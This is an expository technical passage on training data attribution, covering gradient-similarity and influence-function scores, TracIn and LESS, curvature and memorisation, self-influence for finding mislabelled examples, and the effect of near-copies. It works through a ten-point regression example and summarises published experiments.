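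The method scores each training example with a TracIn sum, but uses cosines in place of dot products and the step that Adam would take in place of the training gradient. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each parameter's step by a running measure of its recent gradients. The method selects the 5 per cent of the pool that scores highest against a few examples of the target task. Training on this selection often gave better results than using the whole pool.

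Kachler and colleagues used a one-billion-parameter model to search 10,000 chat examples for 66 toxic ones. Plain gradient similarity took about 23 minutes and scored 0.63 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. LESS took about 80 minutes, three and a half times as long, and scored slightly higher, at 0.66. DataInf took about 84 minutes and scored 0.15. Comparing the model's internal states instead of its gradients took under 4 minutes and scored 0.40.

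The last column of the table gives the values for the common and the rare point with label 1 in the ten-point regression.

| Measure | What it assumes | What it costs | Common, rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | one small training step | one gradient per example | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Cosine | only direction matters | the same | 0.707, 0.707 |
| TracIn, early checkpoint, before multiplying by step size | small steps, each example used once per interval | one gradient per example and checkpoint | 0.6, 0.9 |
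| Curvature-corrected, no damping | training has reached a minimum | gradients plus an inverse Hessian | 0.031, 0.125 |
| Any of these on the last layer or adapters | the chosen part represents the whole | much shorter gradients | not applicable |

### Similar inputs, opposite gradients

Two examples can have the same input but opposite gradients. In the ten-point regression, the common points with labels 1 and 0 share an input, but training on one label pushes θ₁ up and training on the other pushes it down.

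The last layer of a classifier shows how this happens in a network. Write u for the features, the numbers that the layers below pass to the last one, and r for the error, the list of predicted probabilities minus a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. The gradient of the last layer's weights contains every product of an entry of r with an entry of u. The dot product of two such gradients then splits into two factors:

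$$g_{\text{test}}^{\top} g_{\text{train}} = (r_{\text{test}}^{\top} r_{\text{train}})\,(u_{\text{test}}^{\top} u_{\text{train}})$$

Suppose a network gives two almost identical photographs probabilities of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for fox. The first is labelled "cat", so its error is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). The second is labelled "dog", so its error is (0.7, −0.8, 0.1). The features are nearly the same, so their cosine is close to 1, but the cosine of the errors is −0.90, so the gradients point in almost opposite directions. With only two classes, the errors would point in exactly opposite directions.

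When two examples have the same label, the dot product of their errors is never negative. Each error is zero or below for the correct class and zero or above for every other class, so matching entries never have opposite signs. For different labels, Nguyen and colleagues consider the case where the model is equally confident in both correct answers and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other classes. With C classes, the dot product of the errors is then negative, and its magnitude is 1/(C − 1) of that for two examples of the same class. They conclude that gradients from different classes become more nearly perpendicular as the model grows confident. Under their assumptions, though, the cosine between the errors stays at −1/(C − 1), and only the lengths of the errors shrink.

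A mislabelled example has features like those of its true class, but its error points in the wrong direction. In a small three-class experiment, Nguyen and colleagues found that mislabelled examples had large gradients that opposed those of correctly labelled examples from the true class. The relation between their gradients and those of other classes was much less regular.

Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, wanted a measure that labels could not affect. They call two inputs similar if a parameter change that moves the model's output for one also moves its output for the other. To raise the output f at input x by a small amount ε, one can move the parameters by ε∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖². The output at another input x′ then changes by ε times

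$$\frac{\nabla f(x)^{\top}\nabla f(x')}{\lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert^2}$$

This quantity can change if x and x′ are swapped, so the paper also uses the cosine of the two output gradients. By that measure, all eight common points in the ten-point regression have a similarity of 1, whatever their labels. The model cannot distinguish between these points, although training on a point with one label undoes training on a point with the other.

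Charpiat and colleagues became interested in measuring similarity through work on satellite images paired with badly aligned maps of buildings. A network trained on these maps and then used to realign them over three rounds cut the median error from 18 pixels to 3.5. They attribute the improvement to averaging, because the network has to give similar outputs for inputs it treats as similar, so random errors in those inputs' labels partly cancel. At the end of training, each loss gradient mostly reflects such label errors, so it is a poor guide to which inputs the network treats as similar. However, a score meant to predict a change in loss has to take the label into account.

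*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) compares measures for choosing which training example to show a user as an explanation, as in "this is a cat because it resembles this earlier cat". It uses three tests. First, a measure should rank the training examples differently for a trained network than for a random one, since otherwise it ignores the model. Second, the top training example should belong to the class that the model predicted. The third test merges a dataset's classes at random into two and checks whether the top example still comes from the same original class as the test example. The table gives the average success rates on the second and third tests.

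| Measure | Same class | Same original class after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of gradients | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Cosine of curvature-corrected gradients | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Dot product of gradients | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Influence function | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Cosine of last hidden layer | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine of raw inputs | 0.669 | 0.621 |

The gradient cosine did nearly perfectly on the second test largely because the gradient depends on the label through the error. On the third test, the cosine of the errors alone did no better than chance, so finer distinctions must come from the rest of the gradient. Hanawa and colleagues recommend the gradient cosine, but the dot product usually did better in Wei and colleagues' experiments. The two groups had different aims. A training example that resembles the test case makes a convincing explanation, but a less similar one with a large gradient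 may change the model more.

### Format and skill in language models

Training examples can be alike in topic, in the skill they require, or only in the format of the answer. Xia and colleagues say, based on a qualitative look at their selected examples, that these go "beyond surface form cues" and exemplify the reasoning the target task needs. In most collections, however, task and format are correlated. Tests of factual knowledge, for instance, often use multiple choice, so a measure that detects the format would appear to detect the knowledge.

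In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) separated form from content by rewriting five benchmarks in seven answer formats each. The benchmarks cover trivia, reading comprehension, school mathematics, science and predicting the output of code. Two formats ask for a true/false or yes/no judgement, four ask for one of four options under different labels, and one asks for JSON, a structured data format. They used 64 examples from each of the resulting 35 datasets. They computed gradients on the answer alone and left out the parameters that represent the vocabulary, so that shared words could not directly produce the similarity.

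For each pair of datasets, they averaged the cosine over all pairs of examples. To correct for noise in individual gradients, which pulls this average towards zero, they divided it by the square root of the product of the average cosines within each dataset. This correction is unrelated to the Hessian.

Datasets with different tasks but the same class of format had a corrected cosine of about 0.4. Datasets with the same task but different classes of format had one close to 0, about the same as pairs that shared neither. The pattern held in eight models from four families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and from early pretraining to the finished assistant.

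Task still seems to matter once the format is fixed. The correction gives any dataset a cosine of 1 with itself, so a cosine of 0.4 between tasks in the same format leaves a substantial difference for content to explain. The seven formats also have very short answers, often a single letter or word. The gradient of the word "True" can reflect little of how one would work out the answer, and none of the formats asks for a worked solution, where a shared skill would be most likely to appear.

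Kim and colleagues also examined the data that LESS had selected for three target benchmarks. In each selection, the target's own answer format was more common than in the pool, by a factor of 3.7 for letter answers, 2.4 for step-by-step reasoning and 1.9 for short answers. The factor for step-by-step reasoning drops to 1.7 under another labelling scheme. Letter answers made up only 0.9 per cent of the pool, so they came to about 3 per cent of the selection for the letter-answer benchmark. The share of long answers changed more, falling from 68 per cent in the pool to about 14 per cent in that selection.

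LESS may still improve models. Kim and colleagues accept that training on the right format often raises benchmark scores. They object to treating the selected examples as evidence of a shared skill, and to expecting the method to work as well where format and task don't go together.

Work on pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training, also supports the skill reading. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues argue in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* that documents showing how to do something shape a model's reasoning. Grosse and colleagues likewise found that the most influential passages had a more abstract connection to the output in larger models. Kim and colleagues reply that these studies concern something different, the influence of pretraining documents on what a model writes.

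In pretraining, a model learns to predict every token of a document, so any explanation or argument in the text contributes to the gradient. In Kim and colleagues' fine-tuning examples, only the answer contributes. Grosse and colleagues also corrected for curvature, while the format experiment used plain cosine similarity. If Klochkov and Liu are right that high-curvature directions carry sentence structure, the correction should weaken the effect of format. The format experiment did not test this, so its result cannot be assumed to apply to pretraining influence. Findings about pretraining also do not show that fine-tuning gradients capture skills.

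Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared gradients with other ways of judging which examples are alike. They tested 12 methods from families based on gradients, a model's internal states, separate text-embedding models or shared words. They fine-tuned seven models on five datasets each and scored 1,000 documents per combination. For each pair of methods, they checked whether the scores from one could predict which of two documents the other would rank higher. Accuracy, which would be 0.5 by chance, was consistently above 0.75 only when both methods came from the same family. It never exceeded 0.65 between a gradient-based method and one from another family.

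Gradient-based methods agree less than that figure suggests. Plain and curvature-corrected gradients predicted each other's choices well, but their full rankings had a negligible correlation. The prediction test fits a separate weight, which can be negative, for each test example, so a method that ranked everything in reverse would still pass perfectly. The curvature correction in this comparison was DataInf's shortcut, which hardly changed the scores in Wei and colleagues' experiments, and that is hard to reconcile with the negligible correlation here.

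Schoenegger and Roth also read the nearest neighbours of selected examples. On mathematics and code, gradient neighbours tended to share a structure. In one case, the gradient neighbours broke the problem into parts, as the test example did, while the neighbours chosen by internal states did not. In other data, examples of refusing unsafe requests appeared beside examples of stating the model's knowledge cut-off date, which have little in common except the kind of response they call for. Breaking a problem into parts is both a way of laying out an answer and a skill, so separating the two would take an experiment that varies the layout of worked solutions while keeping the reasoning the same.

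## Measuring how unusual a training example is

A training example can be unrepresentative in the sense that the model fits it badly or that few other examples resemble it. Both increase the magnitude of an influence score. A bad fit makes the example's gradient larger, and a lack of similar examples leaves the gradient in a direction of low curvature.

The ten-point regression isolates the effect of rarity, because the model misses all ten labels by 0.5 and the rare points still score four times as high. To isolate the effect of a bad fit, suppose all eight common points should have label 1 but one is mislabeled as 0. The fit becomes (0.875, 0.5), so the model misses the seven correct labels by 0.125 and the wrong one by 0.875. For the test point (1, 1) with label 1.5, each correctly labeled common point now scores 0.002 and the mislabeled one scores −0.014. The curvature is 8 for all eight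 points, so the sevenfold difference in size comes entirely from the model's error on each label.

### Why common examples lie in steep directions

Most classifiers and language models train on the loss ℓ = −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability that the model gives to the label y. Differentiating this loss twice gives

$$\nabla^2 \ell = g\,g^{\top} - \frac{\nabla^2 p(y)}{p(y)}$$

The first term is the outer product of the gradient with itself, a matrix that holds every product of two of its entries. The second term averages to zero when labels occur as often as the model predicts. To see why, weight it by p(y) and add over all possible labels. The result is the second derivative of the total probability, which is always 1 and so has no slope or curvature. For a model whose predicted probabilities match its data, then,

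$$H \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\, g_i^{\top}, \qquad v^{\top} H v \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} (v^{\top} g_i)^2$$

To approximate the curvature along a direction v, take the component of each training example's gradient along v, square it, and sum over the examples. The sum is large if thousands of examples have gradients with a component along v, but small if only one does, unless that example's gradient is very long. When labels are sampled from the model's own probabilities instead of taken from the dataset, the expected outer product of the gradient with itself is called the Fisher information.

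In the original ten-point regression, the outer products add up to 8 × 0.25 = 2 along θ₁ and 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 along θ₂. The Hessian's entries are 8 and 2, four times as large in both directions. The two matrices differ because half the squared error is the likelihood loss for a model whose errors have a variance of 1, while the errors here have a variance of 0.25. Dividing the loss by the actual variance makes them equal.

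Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, found that the loss curves most sharply around rare, mislabelled or conflicting images, which seems to contradict the points above. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. Each memorised example has sharp curvature, but in a different direction, so it mostly disappears when averaged over a dataset. A direction with a curvature of 100 for one example in 10,000 and zero for the rest has an average curvature of 0.01, while a direction with a curvature of 1 for every example has an average of 1.

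Merullo and colleagues tested this on OLMo-2, a language model with seven billion parameters and public training data. They sorted the components of some of its weight matrices by average curvature and deleted the flattest ones in three layers. The share of a set of memorised training passages that the model could complete word for word fell from 99.9 to 3.4 per cent. Its scores on logical reasoning were 95 to 106 per cent of the originals, but its scores on arithmetic were only 66 to 74 per cent. Accuracy on the rarest kinds of factual relations, such as who runs a company, dropped by as much as 78 per cent, while accuracy on some of the most common kinds barely changed. The ordering by frequency is approximate, and the edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Still, the results fit the idea that rarely used knowledge depends on flat directions.

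Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, counted the examples behind each direction. Write $c_i$ for the amount that example i contributes to the curvature along one eigenvector. Their participation ratio is

$$\Psi = \frac{\left(\sum_i c_i\right)^2}{n \sum_i c_i^2}$$

This quantity equals 1 if all n examples contribute equally and 1/n if only one contributes. In the ten-point regression, it is 0.8 for θ₁, which eight of the ten points share, and 0.2 for θ₂.

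In one experiment, researchers added 500 images of random noise with arbitrary labels to CIFAR-10 and trained a small network until it classified every training image correctly. In the network's first layer, the participation ratio fell about tenfold from the steepest directions to the flattest. Real photographs dominated the steepest directions, while noise images dominated the flattest.

When a tenth of the photographs instead had wrong labels, the pattern did not appear. Mislabelled and correctly labelled photographs contributed in the same proportion at every level of curvature. This is probably because a mislabelled photograph of a cat is still an ordinary photograph of a cat, so the network's output for it depends on the same parameters as for other cats, and only the error is unusual. If so, a strange input would stand out in an influence score because of its gradient's direction,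 and a mislabelled one mainly because of its gradient's length.

Still, flat directions seem to hold part of what a network learns in order to fit a wrong label, even if mislabelled images are no more concentrated there than other images. When only the steepest directions of the first layer were kept, the network recovered the true labels of many mislabelled photographs, well above chance. Merullo and colleagues saw a stronger effect in an image model trained with a tenth of its labels randomised. After they deleted flat components in two layers, the model gave 3.5 per cent of the images with randomised labels their wrong training label, down from 81.6 per cent, and gave 66.5 per cent the right one.

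### Where the link breaks down

A network often has more parameters than training examples. With a million parameters and 50,000 examples, the sum of outer products has no curvature in at least 950,000 directions, so it can be inverted only on the directions the gradients span. If no training gradient is a linear combination of the others, this restricted inverse, marked +, gives $g_i^{\top} (\sum_j g_j g_j^{\top})^{+} g_i = 1$ for every example, and the measure can't distinguish common examples from rare ones. Damping restores the distinction because it has little effect along directions that many long gradients share and a large effect elsewhere, but the result then depends on the damping constant.

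Gradients close to zero cause another problem. Suppose a two-class linear classifier gives every training example's correct label a probability of 0.99. Each example's contribution to the true curvature carries a factor of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, while its outer product carries a factor of 0.01² = 0.0001, so the sum of outer products is 99 times too small. The approximation is accurate only if a model with 99 per cent confidence is wrong one time in a hundred, but this model is never wrong on its training data. The Fisher information avoids the error because it includes every possible label, weighted by the probability the model gives it.

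Finally, the Hessian of a trained network is not purely a sum of squares, because it usually has some negative eigenvalues. Dawid and colleagues note that the number of clearly steep directions is only about the number of classes minus one. In the full Hessian, a direction can also be flat because positive and negative contributions from many examples cancel, so a low eigenvalue doesn't necessarily mean that few examples depend on that direction.

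### Leverage and self-influence

For linear regression, statisticians have a measure of unusualness that leaves out the error altogether. The leverage of training point i is

$$h_i = x_i^{\top} \left( \sum_j x_j x_j^{\top} \right)^{-1} x_i$$

A point's leverage is how much the model's prediction at that point rises when the point's own label rises by 1. In the ten-point regression, raising one common point's label by 1 raises its group's average by 1/8, so its leverage is 1/8. A rare point's leverage is 1/2. Leverages lie between 0 and 1 and add up to the number of parameters, which here is 8 × 1/8 + 2 × 1/2 = 2.

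Self-influence, an example's score on its own loss, combines leverage with the error:

$$g_i^{\top} H^{-1} g_i = (\text{error}_i)^2 \times h_i$$

The table gives all three quantities for the version of the regression in which one common point has the wrong label.

| Training point | Number of them | Size of error | Leverage | Self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| common, correct label 1 | 7 | 0.125 | 1/8 | 0.002 |
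| common, wrong label 0 | 1 | 0.875 | 1/8 | 0.096 |
| rare | 2 | 0.5 | 1/2 | 0.125 |

Leverage depends only on the inputs, so it doesn't distinguish the wrong label from the seven correct ones. Self-influence does, but it is even higher for the two rare points, so anyone using it to look for labelling mistakes would check those two first.

High leverage also tends to reduce a point's error, since a point with a strong pull on the fit draws the prediction towards its own label. The extreme case is a dataset with just one rare point. If that point has label 1, least squares sets θ₂ to exactly 1. The point's leverage is 1 and its error and gradient are both 0, so its influence score is 0 on every test example, even though it alone determines θ₂. Retraining without the point from θ = (0, 0) would leave θ₂ at 0, and the model would predict 0.5 instead of 1.5 for the test input (1, 1).

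Self-influence therefore rises with rarity, but falls to zero for a point that is alone in its group. When labels are evenly mixed, each point has a self-influence of 0.031 in a group of eight, 0.063 in a group of four and 0.125 in a group of two. Dividing the predicted change in parameters by 1 − h corrects the estimate for points with high leverage, but for a point alone in its group it gives zero divided by zero.

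### Measuring memorisation by retraining

A large network can fit nearly every training example, so an example it has memorised may have almost no gradient, much like the lone rare point. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) measures how much a network's prediction on an example depends on training on it, without using gradients. It defines memorisation as the probability that a network classifies an example correctly when the training set includes it, minus the probability when the training set excludes it. This is self-influence measured by accuracy instead of loss.

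Retraining without each example in turn would take millions of runs for a dataset of 50,000, because every comparison has to average over the randomness of training. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each network on a random 70 per cent of the data. About 70 per cent of the networks were therefore trained on any given example, and the difference in accuracy on that example between these networks and the rest estimates its memorisation. The difference between the same two groups' accuracy on a test example estimates the training example's influence on that test example. The same networks can be reused for every training example. Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 networks each for MNIST and CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and 2,000 for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection.

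About 32 per cent of the ImageNet training examples had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing an equal number of random examples. The most memorised images were a mixture of atypical, ambiguous and mislabelled ones.

Feldman and Zhang then looked for pairs of one training example and one test example from the same class. The training example had to have a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and raise the chance of classifying the test example correctly by at least 0.15.

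| Dataset | Pairs | Test examples in them | Share of test set | Test examples with only one such training example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

The last column matters most for their argument. Feldman's earlier theoretical work described datasets as mixtures of many subpopulations, a large share of them rare. If a subpopulation has a single training example, a network can get the rest of that subpopulation right only by memorising the example. The network cannot distinguish such an example from a mislabelled one using the training data alone, so the most accurate strategy is to memorise both. The table is consistent with this account, since most affected test examples rely on one training example each.

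Retraining without the training examples in the CIFAR-100 pairs gave further support. Mean accuracy over 100 runs fell from 76.06 to 73.52 per cent on the whole test set and from 72.14 to 45.38 per cent on the 888 test examples in the pairs. Those 888 account for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost on the whole test set, so removing the training examples barely affected accuracy on the other test examples.

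Still, most memorised examples had no test example that clearly benefited from them. In CIFAR-100, 18,099 training examples passed the memorisation threshold, and at most 1,015 of them, under 6 per cent, can appear in a pair. Some of the others may be useless, and some may help several test examples a little. The test set is also a fifth the size of the training set, so a subpopulation with one training image would have 0.2 test images on average. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-copies or photographs taken together, but they made up less than 20 per cent of the pairs. The selection is fairly stable. Two separate sets of 2,000 networks gave 1,095 and 1,062 pairs for CIFAR-100, and about 82 per cent of each list also appeared in the other.

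Feldman and Zhang also conclude from these findings that any technique limiting memorisation will reduce accuracy most on under-represented groups. Researchers had already observed this with differential privacy, which limits how much a model can depend on any one record. Compressing a model may have a similar effect.

Training thousands of networks takes too much computation for most purposes. Garg and colleagues' curvature measure, averaged over training, takes less and agrees closely with Feldman and Zhang's memorisation scores. Feldman and Zhang also tried retraining only the last layer, which was 720 times faster, but the number of CIFAR-100 examples above the memorisation threshold fell from 18,099 to 38. They also found 457 high-influence pairs this way, most with no visible similarity. The earlier layers have already placed a memorised example among the others of its class before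 it reaches the last layer. A highly unusual image may therefore look typical there, so influence methods that use only last-layer gradients may miss how unusual it is.

### Finding mislabelled examples

Researchers have long used self-influence to find wrong labels. Zhu and Cangelosi explain that a mislabeled example gets little support from the rest of the data, so the model has to adjust specifically to fit it. Someone can sort the training set by self-influence and check the labels, starting with the highest scores.

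Pruthi and colleagues used this task to compare TracIn with older methods. They gave a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images the wrong label that a trained model scored highest, then trained a new network on the result. More than 80 per cent of the wrong labels were in the top fifth of TracIn's ranking, compared with fewer than half for influence functions and representer points. All three methods used only the last layer, so TracIn's advantage may come from its use of earlier checkpoints, because by the end of training the network fitted 99.6 per cent of the training labels, including most of the wrong ones.

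Even with this result, a person would still have a lot of checking to do. The top fifth contains 10,000 images, and somewhat more than 4,000 of them have wrong labels, so over half could be labeled correctly. In real data, some of those would be the rare but valid examples that Feldman and Zhang found useful, and deleting them automatically would do harm.

The gap between methods is smaller on simpler data. *f-INE* (2025) presents a method that accounts for randomness in training and compares it with other detectors on MNIST with a fifth of the labels changed. The method did about as well as TracIn and on average beat influence functions by 3.8 per cent and TRAK by 13.9 per cent.

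A detector can use influence on test examples instead of self-influence. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) adds up each training example's influence on the test examples that the model gets wrong, and treats the most harmful training examples as suspect. Flipped labels stood out clearly on MNIST but less so on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, where many correctly labelled images also appeared harmful.

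### Scores from a single checkpoint

The features that make self-influence useful for finding errors can also make it a misleading measure of what a model learns from an example. Vo, Nguyen and Gupta (2026) call this hard-sample bias in *TAKE*. They wanted to replace a large text dataset with a tiny one that trains a model nearly as well, so they needed to know which examples were informative. Near the end of training, the model has fitted the clean examples and their gradients are close to zero, so noisy examples rank highest.

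They prove a version of this. Suppose every clean example has a gradient no longer than a, and every noisy one has a gradient at least as long as b. Let κ be the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian divided by the smallest. Then

$$\text{average noisy self-influence} - \text{average clean self-influence} \;\geq\; \frac{b^2 - \kappa a^2}{\lambda_{\max}}$$

The right-hand side is positive only if b is more than √κ times a. Vo and colleagues call this condition mild, but κ can be huge in a network with many nearly flat directions. If κ is a million, the noisy gradients have to be more than a thousand times as long as the clean ones before the bound guarantees anything. The requirement is this strict because the bound must hold even when clean gradients lie in the flattest direction and noisy ones in the steepest. This can happen when the clean examples are rare and the noisy ones are ordinary examples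 with wrong labels.

In the regression with one wrong label, κ is 4, so the ratio of gradient lengths would have to exceed 2, but it is only 0.875 / 0.5 = 1.75. The wrongly labelled point has a self-influence of 0.096, compared with an average of 0.029 for the correctly labelled points. Both rare points have higher self-influence than the wrongly labelled point, even though their labels are correct.

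Noisy examples also do not always keep long gradients. Bernstein and colleagues trained their networks until the networks fitted every wrong label, and at that stage all the gradients are small. Networks tend to learn clean patterns first, so noisy examples probably dominate most after a network has learned the clean examples and before it has fitted the noisy ones. The weight that a single checkpoint gives to noisy examples would then depend on when training stopped. Vo and colleagues instead combine gradient lengths from the whole run, and give less weight to examples whose gradients stay long.

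In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) use a related measure that scores an example by how far its update moves the parameters towards their final values. The measure penalises long gradients by subtracting the squared length of the update, which tends to be large for noisy text. They divided text into five equal groups by how hard it was for a trained model to predict. In one model with 1.4 billion parameters, the hardest fifth accounted for about 20 per cent of the total score early in training and about 25 per cent in the middle, before the groups' shares evened out again. Hard text therefore contains more than noise, and its estimated value depends on the stage of training.

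### The effect of answer length

In language models, short answers tend to have large gradients because the loss is an average over tokens. This raises their self-influence as well as their dot products. In *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation*, Nikdan, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model and found, on four datasets, a consistent negative correlation between the norm of an example's gradient and the number of tokens in its answer. Xia and colleagues found the same for both the raw gradient and the step that Adam would take.

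Suppose each token's gradient has length 1 and the gradients of different tokens are perpendicular. The average over T tokens then has length 1/√T, which is 0.5 for a four-token answer and 0.1 for a hundred-token one. Self-influence depends on the square of this length, so with equal curvature the short answer scores 25 times as high, even if the model fits every token equally badly. Real token gradients overlap, which weakens the effect, but in Xia and colleagues' experiments it was still strong enough that choosing data by dot product sometimes gave a worse model than choosing at random.

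Besides using cosines, Xia and colleagues suggest selecting individual tokens, because only some tokens in an answer help with the target task. Summing the token losses instead of averaging them would reverse the problem by favoring long answers. Under the same assumptions, the gradient's length would be √T, so the hundred-token answer would have 25 times the self-influence of the four-token one.

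## Near-copies and groups of similar examples

A model can learn something important from a training example whose influence score is close to zero, because it can learn the same thing from other examples in the dataset. In the ten-point regression, only the common points determine θ₁, yet each scores just ±0.03125. If their number doubles from eight to sixteen, with the labels in the same proportion, the fit and the gradients stay the same, but the curvature along θ₁ rises from 8 to 16. The score of each common point with label 1 therefore halves to 0.0156, while the total for all common points with label 1 stays at 0.125. With 8,000 common points, that total would still be 0.125, and each point in it would score 0.00003.

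In language models, copies also shrink the gradients, because a token's gradient includes a factor of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If repetition raises p from 0.5 to 0.99, this factor becomes 50 times smaller.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, measured how repetition affects several scoring methods. They fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter language model on invented functions that each always return the same value, so the answers could only come from the training documents. They varied the number N of differently worded documents per function and measured what share of a function's N documents ranked among the N highest-scoring ones. As N rose from 1 to 50, this share fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC.

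The problem came partly from the factor of 1 − p and partly from averaging a document's score over all its tokens, most of which are unrelated to the fact. In one test with 50 documents per function, plus irrelevant documents that imitated the question's format, the plain dot product of gradients found 1 per cent of the right documents. It found all of them once Yu and colleagues dropped the factor and counted only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens. The plain dot product doesn't use the Hessian, so curvature shared between copies did not cause its failure.

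However, finding the documents that state a fact differs from predicting a leave-one-out effect. If fifty documents state the same fact, removing one should change almost nothing, so a score near zero is correct. Without the factor of 1 − p, the score no longer estimates the leave-one-out effect, but it may be better at finding documents that matter jointly. On a separate fact-tracing benchmark, Yu and colleagues removed the highest-ranked documents and retrained. Leaving out the factor increased the drop in accuracy for TRAK from 8 to 40 per cent at the largest number of removals.

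### Near-copies in retraining experiments

Near-copies of an example lower its measured effect as well as its estimated score. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, on 1,500 question-answer records. A thousand records were unique. The other 500 came from 100 questions with five versions of the answer each: the original and four near-copies, each with one token replaced by a random one.

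They trained 1,000 models, each on a random half of the records. They measured influence much as Feldman and Zhang did, but used the decrease in loss instead of the increase in accuracy.

| Average over records | Unique records | Records with near-copies |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence | 1.410 | 0.495 |
| Overlap of the model's answer with the true one (BLEU) | 0.070 | 0.363 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

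BLEU measures how much wording two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 1. Here it compares the true answer with the one the model writes when given only the question. Self-influence, used as a measure of memorisation, was about a third as high for records with near-copies as for unique records, but their BLEU scores were about five times as high. Someone who used self-influence to look for text that a model might leak would therefore overlook the records most at risk. Among records with near-copies, the models reproduced some answers much more closely than others (the standard deviation of BLEU was 0.313).

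A model trained without one version of an answer has still been trained on at least one of the other four 15 times out of 16. If any single version were enough for the model to learn the answer fully, self-influence would be a sixteenth of its value for a unique record, but the measured value is about a third. More versions probably keep lowering the loss after the first, and a near-copy with a wrong token is an imperfect substitute for the original.

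The ratio in the last row gives a simple check for near-copies. A unique record influences itself far more than any other record does, but when a record has near-copies, several other records influence it almost as much as it influences itself. In the ten-point regression, the ratio is exactly 1 for every common point, because the other common points with the same label affect its loss as much as it does.

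Meeus and colleagues tried the check with 1,000 networks and 20,000 CIFAR-10 images. Among images with above-median self-influence, the one with the lowest ratio had an influence of 0.6680 on itself, and another image had an influence of 0.6681 on it. The two images were near-copies, and the five targets with the next-lowest ratios also had near-copies. Leaving out images with low self-influence makes sense because the ratio can also be close to 1 when no training example has much influence on the target. One can also compute the ratio from estimated scores, but this experiment tested it only on effects measured by retraining.

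Chance differences between training runs can reverse the order of near-copies in a ranking, so that order often means little. *SCARV* (2026) compares rankings of the same data from simple classifiers trained with different random seeds. On a collection of sentence pairs, the average rank correlation between runs was 0.88 for a TracIn-style score and 0.33 for a ranking by loss. Taking each example's median over five runs raised these figures to 0.93 and 0.63. Also pooling the scores of similar examples raised them only slightly further, to 0.94 and 0.64. These correlations cover whole datasets, so they don't show how much of the instability came from near-copies.

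### When every example is replaceable

Every example in a dataset can have a leave-one-out effect of exactly zero. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (Bai and Zhi, 2026) divides a dataset into modes, which are groups of interchangeable examples. A model that has seen at least one member of a mode is correct on the whole mode, and each mode with no member in the training set adds a fixed amount ρ to the model's error. If every mode has at least two members, removing any one example leaves at least one other member of its mode, so the error does not change.

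The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, gives these examples some credit. It adds the examples one at a time, credits each with the drop in error when it is added, and averages this credit over all possible orders. Only the first member of each mode lowers the error, by ρ. In a mode with m members, each has a 1/m chance of being first and so receives ρ/m.

The ten-point regression behaves this way if all eight common points have label 1. Least squares then sets θ₁ to 1, and removing up to seven of them changes nothing. Removing all eight would leave θ₁ at 0 when training starts from θ = (0, 0), which lowers the prediction at (1, 1) by 1. The Shapley value gives each common point an eighth of the credit for that difference. Influence scores cannot recover this credit, even for the group as a whole, because all eight gradients are zero at the trained parameters,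 as is the gradient of a rare point alone in its group. TracIn can recover it because it also uses gradients from earlier checkpoints.

The coverage argument requires strong assumptions. It assumes that a single member covers its whole mode, that members of the same mode are indistinguishable to the model, and that the target may vary only between modes. Bai and Zhi also assume that modes have equal sizes and costs, though the zero leave-one-out values don't depend on this.

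They do not expect the assumptions to hold exactly on real data. In their check on image features, groups of similar images accounted for 46 to 74 per cent of the variation in the target. The original ten-point regression violates the last assumption because common points have both labels, and its scores are small but not zero. The GPT-Neo experiment violates the first assumption because self-influence fell to a third of its value for unique records, rather than a sixteenth.

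This argument matters for choosing training data, where people often take the examples with the highest scores. Suppose a large pool has ten modes of equal size and importance, and we can choose ten examples. If every example has the same score, taking the top ten amounts to a random draw, which covers 10 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or about 6.5, modes on average. Choosing each example by taking into account the ones already chosen covers all ten modes.

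When modes differ in size, a preference for rare examples can help. Bai and Zhi describe a pool of nine unique examples and one mode with 91 members. A score that favours rarity would pick all nine unique examples, while nine random draws would miss most of them.

### Adding up the scores of a group

When removing one copy has little effect because the others remain, one can instead estimate the effect of removing them all. The influence formula is linear in the training gradient, so its estimate for a group is the sum of its estimates for the members.

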